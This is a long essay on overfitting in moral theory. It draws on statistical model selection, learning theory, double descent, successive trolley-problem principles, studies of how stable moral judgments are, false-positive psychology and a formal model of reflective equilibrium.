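Theory A scores better, although it gets three verdicts wrong. When n is not much larger than k, statisticians add 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the AIC. This adds 1.5 to A and 60.7 to B. Taken literally, B's corrected score means that B would predict the man's next verdicts worse than a coin flip, even though it fits every verdict so far.

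Neither theory does well on description length. We can record 20 yes-or-no verdicts in 20 binary digits, fewer than even a short English sentence takes. A theory that took 100 binary digits to state and matched 85% of verdicts would save about 0.4 digits per verdict, so it would shorten the total description only if there were more than about 250 verdicts.

The uncorrected result is also fragile. If A missed one more verdict, its AIC would be 26.0, equal to B's. If we could rewrite B in ten clauses instead of twelve, its AIC would be 22, lower than A's.

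The numbers only illustrate the idea. Akaike's derivation assumes large samples and parameters that vary continuously, which moral clauses do not. It fails when the best value of a parameter lies at the edge of its range, as B's error rate of zero does. It also assumes that future cases will come from the same source as the old ones, but philosophers deliberately invent new cases to challenge existing theories. And a low AIC, like a high score against scrambled verdicts, may reflect only a consistent prejudice.

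A supporter of B could also evade the penalty by finding twelve clauses that fit and then declaring them fixed. Only the error rate would then be adjustable, and B's AIC would fall from 26 to 2. Forster and Sober noticed this difficulty, now known as the sub-family problem. *Simplicity and the sub family problem for model selection* argues that trading fit against simplicity works only among models that we have some positive reason to consider apart from the current data. Nobody had a reason to consider those exact twelve clauses before seeing the 20 verdicts. The same applies to the principles that a language model returns. They are finished text with no visible adjustable parts, so we have to count the clauses the model could have written as well as those it wrote.

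### Theories that give no warning of false data

Philosophers seldom count parameters, and Timothy Williamson thinks their theories are worse as a result. In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of a book he published in 2024, Williamson compares a verdict on a thought experiment to a measurement. Repeating the measurement doesn't guarantee that it is right, because people rely on heuristics, quick ways of answering a question that usually work, and a heuristic that everyone shares will mislead everyone in the same cases. One of his examples, from *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, is our habit of adding up reasons as if they were weights on a scale, which sometimes gives the wrong answer.

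A large collection of verdicts will almost certainly contain some mistakes. If each of 60 verdicts independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%. Yet philosophers often abandon or complicate a theory because it conflicts with a single verdict that most of them share.

Williamson's main example is the attempt to define knowledge. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until 1963, when Edmund Gettier described people who had justified true beliefs but did not seem to know. Someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock is in a similar position. Philosophers added conditions to deal with such cases, critics found new counterexamples, and the definitions grew longer for decades without converging. Williamson compares this to the student's sequence of polynomials. If a theory can add clauses without penalty,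 it can fit a false verdict as easily as a true one, and in his words, "No data point will be a suspicious outlier."

The remedy is easy to abuse. Anyone with a simple theory could dismiss every awkward verdict as an outlier. Someone who defines knowledge as justified true belief, for example, could say that our verdict on Gettier's cases is mistaken. Williamson replies that anyone who says this must identify the heuristic responsible, give independent evidence that we use it, and show how it produces this verdict. They must also explain why "know" still refers to justified true belief when people do not use it that way. He knows of no promising attempt. Someone who overrides a moral intuition for the sake of a tidy theory should have to meet at least the first three demands.

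### Replies to Williamson

*Biting Bullets*, Daniel Greco's post about the book, illustrates how a model can lose predictive power as it becomes more flexible. A fair die lands behind a screen, and we tell someone that the number is prime. On the standard model of belief, she now thinks that 2, 3 and 5 are equally likely and will refuse a bet on 4. This model cannot represent a person who is unsure whether 4 is prime. We can fix that by doubling the possibilities from six to twelve, so that each number has one version in which it is prime and one in which it isn't. But then the model implies nothing about how she will bet on 4 unless we stipulate it.

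Greco (2025), reviewing *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, calls Williamson "a paradigmatic bullet biter", someone who keeps a simple theory and accepts its strange consequences. Greco also points to a tension with Williamson's earlier work, which identified a person's evidence with what she knows. Evidence in that sense is always true, while the "data" in the new book can be false. Some readers discussing the review at Leiter Reports, in *Williamson "the bullet-biter"*, thought the change was larger than Greco allowed, and one doubted that scientists or anyone else rely on the distinction between evidence and data. The distinction seems useful for moral intuitions, at least, because a person can treat her intuitions as a reason to believe something without assuming that they are all true.

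Another reader objected that some robust patterns of judgment are what a theory should explain. When competent speakers consistently use a sentence in a certain way, that is a fact about what the sentence means, and a theory of meaning should not dismiss it as an error. In ethics, the objection is stronger on a constructivist view, because a realist can reply that everybody may be making the same mistake.

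A third reader asked why we should accept the simple theory at all. A geometer who doubts one of Euclid's axioms and knows of no alternative can suspend judgment until someone develops one. The man with 20 verdicts could do the same. Theory A is better than theory B, but he may reasonably think that three errors in 20 are too many and wait for a theory C.

### What a parameter count misses

Williamson admits that counting parameters is crude. A sine curve has three: the height of its waves, their frequency and their starting point. At a high enough frequency, the waves lie so close together that the curve can fit all sorts of data, including data that lie exactly on a cubic curve. A cubic has four coefficients, so by this count the sine curve is simpler, although no scientist would choose it without some reason to expect waves. Williamson adds that we can encode any finite list of real numbers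 as a single real number, as Georg Cantor proved, so we can rewrite a model with a hundred parameters as a model with one.

Relabelling parameters as constants doesn't avoid the problem either. Kit Fine suggested that one component of his theory of meaning should count as a constant, like the speed of light. Williamson replied that as long as people don't know a constant's value, they can propose different values to protect a theory.

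A vague word can make a moral theory flexible, much as a high frequency lets a sine curve fit scattered data points. "Do what a reasonable person would do" is a single clause, but it will fit any set of verdicts if we decide case by case what is reasonable. Argumenta's call for papers, *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, asks whether formal modelling could make the degrees of freedom of philosophical theories precise.

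In statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when learning from examples works, researchers measure the flexibility of a class of models by what it could fit. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give the example of a shopper who wants to predict which mangoes are good from their colour and softness. She plots the mangoes she has tried on a chart and draws a straight line to separate the good from the bad. If she has tried three mangoes and their points do not lie in a row, some line will separate them correctly whichever ones are good. With four, there is always at least one way of dividing them into good and bad that no line can match. The capacity of straight lines on this chart is therefore three. If she instead classified mangoes by whether a sine curve was above or below zero, the capacity would be infinite, even if she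 could adjust only the curve's frequency.

The field's central theorem is that a class of models has finite capacity if and only if, whatever the source of the data, the models' performance on a large enough sample is a reliable guide to their performance on new cases. The lower the capacity, the stronger the guarantee. Like Akaike's result, the theorem assumes that old and new cases come independently from the same source.

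### Networks that fit random labels

Modern neural networks seem to be an exception to this advice. A neural network has a very large number of adjustable weights, which training changes in small steps to reduce the network's errors. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), trained networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced every label with a random one and trained the networks again with the same settings. The networks still fitted the random labels perfectly. Yet networks this flexible classify most new images correctly when they are trained on true labels.

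Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of random labels from none to all. The networks fitted the training images perfectly every time. Their error on new images rose with that proportion, reaching 90% when all the labels were random, which is the error rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

These results partly support the complaint that "it could have fitted anything, so the fit means nothing". A perfect fit to the training images is equally likely whether the labels are true or random, so its likelihood ratio is about 1. The fitted network may still be useful, though, and we can find out by testing it on held-out cases, which played no part in training. The same test would work for a flexible moral system. A system that was only guessing would get 18 or more of 20 held-out yes-or-no verdicts right about once in 5,000 attempts.

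### Why a perfect fit is sometimes harmless

On the classical account, a model's error on new data first falls as we add parameters, because the model can represent more of the real pattern, and then rises as it starts to fit noise. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to cases in which the error peaks and then falls again, which they called double descent.

The peak comes at about the point where the model can first fit its training data perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the model there has just enough freedom to fit the sample, which makes it extremely sensitive to noise. The student was in this position because only one polynomial with five coefficients passes through her five readings, however wildly it swings. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) shows the same peak in polynomial curve-fitting when the number of parameters equals the number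 of observations. With fifty coefficients, infinitely many polynomials would pass through the five points, some much smoother than others. In linear regression, the standard training method, started near zero, picks the fit with the smallest coefficients overall. Extra parameters can therefore improve predictions by giving the method better perfect fits to choose from, but a larger model isn't guaranteed to do better.

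Part of the puzzle may come from measuring complexity by the number of parameters. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that double descent generally does not appear when researchers study how language models improve with size, perhaps because common precautions, such as stopping training early, prevent it. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) revisits an experiment with decision trees, which sort cases by asking a series of questions. The experimenters first raised the limit on a single tree's end points from 1 to 2,000, then kept that limit and increased the number of trees from 1 to 20. Averaging many trees smooths out their individual mistakes, so in the second stage the predictions became steadier even as the parameter count rose. By the paper's measure, neural networks can also become less complex as they gain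 parameters. But when a model's features stay fixed during training, complexity rises with their number and the second descent remains, so a better measure does not explain every case.

### Whether it could have fitted anything so simply

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning Is Not so Mysterious or Different* that we can let a model represent almost anything, as long as it is mildly biased toward simpler solutions among those that fit. Research by the physicist Ard Louis suggests that neural networks already have such a bias, which the University of Oxford describes as "an inbuilt Occam's razor".

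Counting shows why the preference for short principles matters. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible combinations of 200 yes-or-no verdicts, and a model that can write principles of any length could fit them all. But there are fewer than 2¹⁰¹ sets of principles that take 100 binary digits or less, roughly one English sentence in an efficient code. These can fit fewer than one combination in a billion billion billion. If the model finds principles that short that fit a person's 200 verdicts, her verdicts almost certainly follow a pattern, even though the model could have fitted any other verdicts with longer principles. This argument works only if we fix the code before seeing the verdicts and the principles settle each case without further judgment about what is "reasonable".

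A matching guarantee covers new cases. If principles that take b binary digits to write down fit m verdicts perfectly, then with 95% confidence their error rate on new cases from the same source is at most (b ln 2 + ln 20)/m. With 1,000 verdicts, this limit is about 7% for principles of 100 digits and about 70% for principles of 1,000 digits. The 70% limit is useless because flipping a coin would give an error rate of only 50%.

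Sterkenburg and colleagues are not satisfied with explanations that rely on the simplicity of the fitted model. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas many recent accounts call an individual network simple because its weights are small or its description is short. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects these properties to success on new data, and that the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar rule of method. The guarantee above holds whichever principles we give the short codes to, so it doesn't explain why short principles should fit real images or real verdicts either.

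Whether simpler principles are more likely to be true depends on the subject. John Norton, in *Model Selection*, denies that there is a universal principle of parsimony and thinks that appeals to simplicity stand in for background facts. Dubova and colleagues (2025) give the example of aspirin. It may be reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug does nothing, but we know that aspirin affects the body in several ways, so it is more reasonable to expect several side effects than none. If morality is more like aspirin, with many separate considerations, a preference for short principles will lead us away from the truth. We cannot use a person's verdicts to settle whether morality is like this unless we already know which of them are right.

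In a note on the success of AI, Williamson sees little in it for philosophers. A network trained on people's answers to thought experiments might predict their answers to new ones, but it would provide no intelligible theory, and it would not reveal which answers were false. A language model that writes out explicit principles could meet the first objection, but the second is harder to meet. In the experiment with random labels, tests on new images exposed the errors because those images had correct labels. If somebody had labelled every cat a dog in both the training and test images, the networks would have passed the tests.

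## Principles revised to fit trolley cases

In the literature on runaway trolleys, philosophers have for decades proposed a principle in one paper and amended it in another to fit a new case. Readers can therefore see which clauses they added and why, which most published moral theories do not show.

### From a trolley to a tractor

In *The Trolley Problem*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985) set out to solve a problem posed by Philippa Foot. A trolley's brakes fail, and the driver will run over five workers unless he steers onto a side track, where he will run over one. In another case, a surgeon could save five dying patients by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs. Everyone Thomson asked said that the driver may steer onto the side track but that the surgeon must not operate, although each action would kill one person and save five.

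Foot's explanation was that killing one person is worse than letting five die. The surgeon has to choose between killing one and letting five die, so she must not operate. The driver will kill somebody either way, and killing five is worse than killing one.

Thomson then imagined that the driver has fainted and that a bystander can turn the trolley by throwing a switch. A bystander who does nothing kills nobody, so Foot's principle tells him to let the five die. Thomson thought that he is permitted to throw the switch, so she looked for a different principle.

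Thomson considered Kant's idea that we must not use people merely as means. Roughly, we use someone to save others if we could not have saved them had he vanished just before we acted. The surgeon could not save his patients without the young man, but the bystander could still save the people on the main track if the side track were empty. The principle also forbids pushing a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley, a case from her *Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem* (1976).

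In her next case, Thomson bent the side track into a loop that rejoins the main track. If the man on the loop were not large enough to stop the trolley, it would come round and hit the five from the other side. The bystander now needs him there to save the five, so the principle forbids turning the trolley. Thomson could not believe that an extra stretch of track made such a large moral difference.

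Frances Kamm has also tried to explain why people judge such cases differently, in lectures published as *Trolley Problem Mysteries*. In her Tractor Case, both the trolley and a deadly tractor are heading for the five. If the bystander turns the trolley, it hits one person, and the collision stops the tractor. In Tractor Case II, the turning trolley still hits the person, but it also presses a switch that stops the tractor, so hitting the person does not help save the five.

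The ban on using people forbids turning the trolley in the first Tractor Case and allows it in the second. If we accept both results and also agree with Thomson about the loop, we need a clause that separates the loop from the first Tractor Case. One such clause is an exception for dangers that the rescue itself creates. A rescuer may then rely on someone's body to stop a trolley she has sent round a loop, but not to stop a tractor that was coming anyway.

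| Case | Verdict to fit | Killing is worse than letting die | Do not use people | Do not use people, with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | May | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Surgeon | May not | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Bystander | May | Misses | Fits | Fits |
| Footbridge | May not | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Loop | May | Misses | Misses | Fits |
| Tractor Case | May not | Fits | Fits | Fits |
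| Tractor Case II | May | Misses | Fits | Fits |

Each revision improves the fit, and the last principle matches all seven verdicts. But in 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the bystander may not throw the switch. If her later view is right, the verdicts on the loop case and Tractor Case II presumably have to change too, and then Foot's principle, the oldest of the three, fits all seven.

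### Moral models

Audrey Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, extends Williamson's worry about overfitting to ethics and argues that moral philosophers have no accepted safeguard.

Powers treats many moral principles as models, which take a description of a case and predict a verdict. Moral laws, if there are any, help to make acts wrong, whereas a model only predicts whether an act is wrong and can be useful without being strictly true. Physicists, for example, rely on the Standard Model of particle physics even though it leaves out gravity.

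Powers's example of an overfitted model comes from Kant, who told us to treat humanity in every person as an end but also defended the superiority of husbands over wives. His principle does not mention sex, so it seems to condemn an unequal marriage contract. People around him saw nothing wrong with such contracts. A philosopher who trusted their verdict could fit it by adding a clause that places husbands above wives. Powers does not claim that Kant reasoned this way, but identifies four problems with a model that contains such a clause:

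- The clause is ad hoc. Its only purpose is to fit the verdict on marriage, so the model deserves little credit for fitting it.
- A model that accepts clauses so freely can fit anything, and it will suggest connections between descriptions and verdicts where there are none.
- The model makes bad predictions. If husbands rank above wives, unequal incomes and inequality in public life look acceptable too.
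- The model no longer helps us find bad data. Without the clause, Kant's principle conflicts with the verdict on marriage, which is a reason to doubt the verdict.

Scientists often check for overfitting by testing a model on held-out cases. Powers is unsure that ethicists should do the same, because it is unclear which cases to hold back and whether we have enough good ones to spare. It is also hard to tell when a moral model has failed. We can check a forecast of cloud by looking up, but we have no similar way to check whether the bystander should have turned the trolley. Powers would use simplicity only to break ties between otherwise equal models. Agreement among models doesn't help much either, since they mostly agree about easy cases and differ about disputed ones.

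Powers proposes instead that we be more selective about cases, and most willing to revise a model for those that a simple rule can generate and that call for the same kind of evaluation. Powers's students can almost always invent a good Gettier case in five minutes, which suggests that a simple rule generates such cases. For trolley cases, the rule might be that someone can harm one person to save many, which generates the bystander and footbridge cases. Powers doubts that this rule generates the Tractor Cases without an extra clause, so if a model gives strange results for them, the mistake may have been applying the model to those cases.

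### Trying out the proposal

Taken literally, the rule also generates the Tractor Cases, because in both a bystander can harm one person to save five. We could exclude them by requiring that the five face only one danger, but we would need a reason other than protecting our principle. Otherwise, we could dismiss any counterexample by changing the rule after seeing which cases cause trouble.

Contrived cases can also be unusually informative because they can isolate one factor. The two Tractor Cases differ mainly in whether hitting the person is what stops the tractor. Powers accepts that some cases like these may turn out to be very important for other reasons.

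The proposal would not have helped Kant either. Unequal marriage was common and easy to describe. His mistake was in his verdict on it, which a rule for selecting cases would not have changed.

A rule is more useful for generating new cases. "One adult promises to obey another for life" covers a wife who promises to obey her husband, a husband who promises to obey his wife and a man who promises to obey his brother. Someone who approved of only the first promise would discover that his verdict depended on sex and would have to defend that.

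This also answers part of Powers's doubt about held-out cases. If a rule can generate hundreds of cases, we have enough to hold some back and can choose them at random. But the rule does not supply correct verdicts, so we would still be testing the model against people's judgments, including their mistakes.

### How often people change their verdicts

Asking people the same question twice is one way to estimate how many mistakes to expect. In *How Stable Are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people in Britain and the United States about six dilemmas in which an agent could sacrifice one person to save five, then asked them again six to eight days later. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it".

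On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a given dilemma, and 14% switched sides, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. Those who switched moved about 3.6 points on average, so most were not just making small changes around the middle of the scale. More than half of participants switched on at least one dilemma.

Only 8% changed their verdict on the surgeon case and 10% on the footbridge. The highest rate, 20%, was for a case where pressing a switch would send poisonous gas away from five workers and towards one. That case is very similar to Thomson's bystander case. If hers is equally unstable, philosophers gave up Foot's principle because of one of the less reliable verdicts in the set.

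Changing one's mind for good reasons is part of reflective equilibrium, and we would expect such a change to last. But when 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, those who had switched before were more likely than the others to switch. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their mind accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, found similar instability in choices about who should get a kidney. Participants compared two patients on features such as years of life gained and time on the waiting list, then chose which one should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session.

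In the larger of the two studies, which analyzed 52 people, participants made their own usual choice more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on three controversial ones. In the smaller study, of 19 people, participants departed from their usual choice 5% to 10% of the time on the pairs meant to be controversial.

Participants in the larger study took longer over the answers that broke with their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. Their choices were least stable when their other answers suggested that the two patients had nearly equal claims. The cases on which two serious moral theories disagree are often close calls, so people's verdicts may be least stable in the cases theorists use to choose between theories.

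Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, which is a simple way of systematizing one day's judgments. With one kind of model, two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since models fitted to a perfectly consistent set of rules agreed on only 89%. Even so, systems built from one person's answers on different days could differ noticeably.

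The switching rates set a minimum for the error rate. If someone says that an agent should do something and a week later says that the agent should not, at least one of the two judgments is wrong. When 14% of pairs conflict in this way, at least 7% of the judgments are wrong. The real figure could be much higher, because errors that people repeat don't show up as switches.

The studies may also overestimate the problem. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people's judgments might be more stable in real life than in an online survey, and that philosophers' judgments might be more stable than the public's. However, other research has found that irrelevant factors influence philosophers too.

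Philosophers can reduce random errors by relying on verdicts that many people share, but Williamson's point about shared heuristics implies that this does not remove errors people have in common. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues showed across six studies with 719 participants that different ways of asking can reverse which of two acts people judge more moral. Asking more people the same question would not reveal which way of asking was misleading.

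### Why more error favours simpler principles

*Why health is not special* (Hanson, 2002) argues that the more error we expect in our intuitions, the more we should prefer simple principles that depend less on context. Someone who distrusts a broad set of intuitions might end up with a principle as simple as utilitarianism.

The ban on using people, including its exception, fits three of the seven verdicts in the first table that Foot's principle does not, and the two agree on the other four. If each verdict independently has the same chance of being wrong, each of the three favours the ban by the chance that the verdict is right divided by the chance that it is wrong. We multiply the three ratios together. For the last column below, we assume that before considering any cases we thought Foot's simpler principle was a thousand times more likely to be true than the ban.

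| Chance that a verdict is wrong | Evidence for the ban with its exception | Which principle is now more likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 970,000 to 1 | The ban, by 970 to 1 |
| 7% | 2,300 to 1 | The ban, by 2.3 to 1 |
| 15% | 180 to 1 | Foot's, by 5.5 to 1 |
| 30% | 13 to 1 | Foot's, by 79 to 1 |

At the minimum error rate of 7%, the more complicated principle is still slightly ahead. At 15% it is behind.

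The three verdicts are probably not independent, however. They all depend on the thought that a bystander may turn a trolley onto someone, and if that is a mistake, all three are likely to be wrong. If we count them as one piece of evidence, at an error rate of 7% they favour the ban by only 13 to 1, and Foot's principle is well ahead.

The table also shows that Hanson's argument should persuade only people who already had reason to expect morality to be simple. If we had started with even odds, the ban would have been more probable at every error rate below 50%. Expecting more error makes the verdicts weaker evidence, so our conclusion depends more on what we believed beforehand.

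### If morality is complicated

Many philosophers think there is no such reason. Pluralists hold that there are several distinct values, which can conflict and have no common scale. Particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, go further and doubt that morality depends on general principles at all.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) uses the pluralists' arguments to question an assumption about language models. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that true statements form a connected web that false ones do not fit. If so, a model could fill gaps in its training data and correct errors by looking for what fits. This is plausible for geography. If New York is east of San Francisco, then San Francisco is west of New York, and anyone who accepts one but denies the other has made a mistake.

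Queloz argues that moral truths may not be connected in this way. Honesty may require me to tell a friend that his novel is bad, while kindness requires me to say nothing. On the pluralist view, both claims can be true, so their conflict is not a sign of error. A model that revised its moral beliefs until they fitted together might discard true ones.

Queloz quotes a 1978 essay in which David Wiggins and Bernard Williams call the search for the "simplest theory" in ethics "nearly meaningless". A simple equation in physics can describe a hidden order in nature, but ethics deals with human concerns that often conflict, and Wiggins and Williams saw no reason to think that any order lies beneath those concerns.

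If they are right, we had no basis for odds of a thousand to one in favour of Foot's principle, and a penalty for extra clauses could lead us to prefer false theories. The loop and the tractor may really be morally different.

Pluralists can also deny that changing one's answer always involves an error. A participant in the kidney study may have to choose between a patient who would gain more years of life and one who has waited longer. If either choice is acceptable, the participant can choose differently at another time without making a mistake. It is harder to excuse someone who says that an agent should divert the gas and later says that the agent should not, unless each answer expresses only one of the conflicting considerations.

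But even if morality is complicated, we need evidence for each complication. In the first table, the exception for dangers that a rescue creates improves the fit to only one verdict, the one about the loop. If the true theory has fifty clauses, we cannot identify them from a few dozen uncertain verdicts. Pluralists who settle each conflict by judging which value matters more in that case do not need to list the clauses, but their view can accommodate any verdict, so its fit with our verdicts is no evidence for it. Someone who suspects that morality is complicated can still use a simple model for now, as long as she does not conclude from it that morality is simple.

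### Predicting choices on the Moral Machine

With enough data, we can test whether adding clauses to a principle improves its predictions. The Moral Machine website collected roughly forty million decisions from visitors about whom a self-driving car should spare when it cannot save everyone. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths used part of these data to improve a model of human moral judgment.

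Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths trained a neural network on some of the decisions people made and tested it on others. The network predicted people's choices well but did not provide principles that anyone could read, so they used it to find gaps in a simpler model whose parts they could interpret. They looked for cases in which the simple model disagreed with the network's predictions, rather than with individual decisions. Human decisions are inconsistent, so every model will miss some of them, and adding a clause for each miss would lead to overfitting. A pattern that the network has learned from a very large number of decisions is more likely to recur than a single surprising answer.

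This gave them a reason to add some clauses and leave out others. The simple model improved when they added principles about differences between the groups at risk, such as age and sex. They also identified three more specific patterns and confirmed them independently. Trolley theorists have only a few dozen cases and no such network, so they have much less evidence for deciding whether an awkward verdict calls for a new clause.

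Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths call one of the three patterns criminal dehumanization, in which people treat criminals as less than fully human. A clause that gives criminals' lives less weight makes the model more accurate because many visitors to the website gave them less weight, but that accuracy does not show that the visitors were right.

The clause about husbands could have passed the same kind of test. Suppose someone had collected moral verdicts from people around Kant who approved of unequal marriage, built a model from half of those verdicts and tested it on the rest. The clause would probably have helped predict that these people also approved of unequal incomes and of inequality in public life. Powers counts such implications as bad predictions, and they are bad if women and men are moral equals. But they would have counted as successes in a test against those people's own verdicts.

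## Unreported choices in a psychology study and in reflective equilibrium

Unlike most moral philosophers, trolley theorists have published the principles that failed. Experimental psychologists used to leave failed analyses out of their papers, and in 2011 three of them showed how much this matters by producing evidence for an impossible effect.

### A song that made people younger

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, reported an experiment on 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania. Some listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" and the others to "Kalimba", an instrumental. All then gave their date of birth and their father's age. After adjustment for father's age, the average age was 20.1 for students who had heard the Beatles and 21.5 for the others.

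The p-value was 0.04, which means that if the song had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise by chance 4% of the time. Psychologists usually accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05, so by that standard the song had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

The data were real and the statistical methods were standard, but the report left out several facts:

- The researchers had tested 34 students, some of whom heard a third song, "Hot Potato" by the Wiggles.
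- They checked the results after every ten or so students and had not decided in advance when to stop.
- They had also asked how old the students felt, how old their mothers were, what their politics were and which of four Canadian quarterbacks had won an award, among other things.
- Without the adjustment for father's age, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and the p-value rose to 0.33.

The researchers could have used the answers to any of the extra questions as a different outcome, or adjusted for them. For example, students who heard the Beatles said they felt older, but the difference was not statistically significant.

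To find out how much this freedom matters, Simmons and colleagues simulated experiments in which nothing had any effect. They generated 15,000 random samples and counted how often a researcher who tried every available option would get at least one p-value below 0.05.

| What the researcher leaves open | False positives |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
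| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 show nothing | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| The first two of these choices | 14.4% |
| The first three | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

With all four choices open, a researcher has a 60.7% chance of finding a significant effect when none exists, so such a finding is weak evidence. Suppose a single planned test detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time. A significant result is then 0.8 ÷ 0.05 = 16 times as probable if the effect is real. With all four choices open, this likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.607, or about 1.6, even if the researcher never misses a real effect.

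### Why honest researchers do it too

Simmons and colleagues did not think that most researchers were cheating. In about 30 articles, they found that researchers who discarded reaction times as "too fast" used cutoffs of 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, among others. None of these cutoffs is clearly wrong, so a researcher who wants a result can sincerely come to prefer the one that produces it. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018), in *False-Positive Citations*, recalled that psychologists had considered such practices wrong only "the way it is wrong to jaywalk".

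In 2013 Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued that the problem can arise even if a researcher runs only one test, and they called it the "garden of forking paths". Suppose she notices that the fathers of the Beatles group are unusually old, so she adjusts for father's age and tests for a difference once. She hasn't tried several tests in search of a result, but if the mothers had been unusually old instead, she would have adjusted for mother's age. Because her choice of test depends on the data, her chance of a false positive depends on all the tests she might have run.

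### The same choices in ethics

Oona, who looked for a principle of just distribution, made similar choices on her way to reflective equilibrium.

| Choice in an experiment | Choice in reflective equilibrium | What Oona did |
|---|---|---|
| Which observations to exclude | Which judgments count | Set aside her view of the US economy, suspecting envy or ignorance |
| How much weight to give each measurement | How firmly to hold each judgment | Trusted her moral convictions more than her metaphysics |
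| How to define the outcome | How to word principles and judgments | Changed "deserves" to "entitles" |
| What to change when a test fails | What to revise first | Reworded her convictions and kept the principle |
| When to stop collecting data | When to stop adjusting | Stopped at the second principle she tried |

With only two reasonable options at each of these five points, Oona would have had 32 possible routes. In fact there are many more, because, as Knight explains, the judgments that enter a reflective equilibrium can be about anything from a particular institution to an abstract principle. She could have begun with twenty verdicts on particular taxes, or with one general belief about equality.

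Gelman and Loken's point applies to her too. She went through the process once and in good faith. But if her principle had clashed with a different conviction, she would probably have reworded that conviction instead and again reported that everything fitted.

### A reflective equilibrium that a computer can run

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, built a formal model in which we can see exactly what some of these choices do. In the model, a person has a set of commitments, which are the sentences she accepts about some topic, and a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. Three scores, each with a maximum of 1, measure how good the combination is:

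- **Account** is how closely the theory's implications match her current commitments. It falls if a commitment contradicts the theory or does not follow from it. It also falls, but by less, if the theory implies something she has not accepted.
- **Systematicity** is higher when fewer principles have more implications.
- **Faithfulness** is how well she has kept her initial commitments. Adding new ones costs nothing.

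Each score is 1 − x². For account and faithfulness, x is the number of mismatches divided by the number of sentences under discussion, with an implication she has not accepted counting as 0.3 of a mismatch. For systematicity, x is the number of principles after the first, divided by the number of sentences that the theory settles. The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = (a × account) + (s × systematicity) + (f × faithfulness)

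The weights a, s and f add up to 1. Beisbart and colleagues set them at 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The program finds the theory with the highest score given the person's commitments, then the commitments with the highest score given that theory, and repeats these steps until neither changes. If no other combination of theory and commitments scores higher, and the theory implies all of her commitments and nothing else, she is in what Beisbart and colleagues call a full reflective equilibrium.

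One of their examples has seven sentences, which they simply number. To make it concrete, we can read two of them as the principles "always do what leaves the most people alive" and "never kill anyone". The other five are verdicts, and the person starts by accepting all of them:

1. A lifeguard who can rescue either five swimmers or one should rescue the five.
2. A bystander should turn a trolley away from five people and onto one.
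3. Nobody should kill five people to save one.
4. A surgeon should not kill one patient to save five.
5. Nobody should kill one person to save one other.

The principle about leaving the most people alive implies the first three verdicts, contradicts the fourth and does not settle the fifth. The ban on killing implies the last three, contradicts the second and does not settle the first.

In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program first adopts the ban on killing and makes the lifeguard verdict a second principle. It then reverses the trolley verdict to fit. Theory and commitments now match perfectly, and a person might well stop here. But the program then drops the second principle, because the gain in simplicity outweighs the small loss of fit. Nothing now supports the lifeguard verdict, so the program drops the verdict too and ends with the ban on killing alone.

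It could just as easily have ended with the opposite theory, "Always do what leaves the most people alive." That theory gets the same score, and the program breaks ties at random.

The weights matter too. The table shows scores for four views the person might end up with, using three sets of weights. The first set is the published one and the other two are mine. The highest score in each column is in bold.

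| Final view | a = 0.35, s = 0.55, f = 0.10 | a = 0.60, s = 0.10, f = 0.30 | a = 0.35, s = 0.10, f = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on killing alone; lifeguard verdict dropped, trolley verdict reversed | **0.992** | 0.976 | 0.955 |
| Ban on killing and lifeguard principle; trolley verdict reversed | 0.987 | **0.992** | 0.987 |
| The same two principles; trolley verdict kept although it conflicts with them | 0.982 | 0.986 | **0.991** |
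| Every verdict kept as a separate principle | 0.820 | 0.967 | 0.967 |

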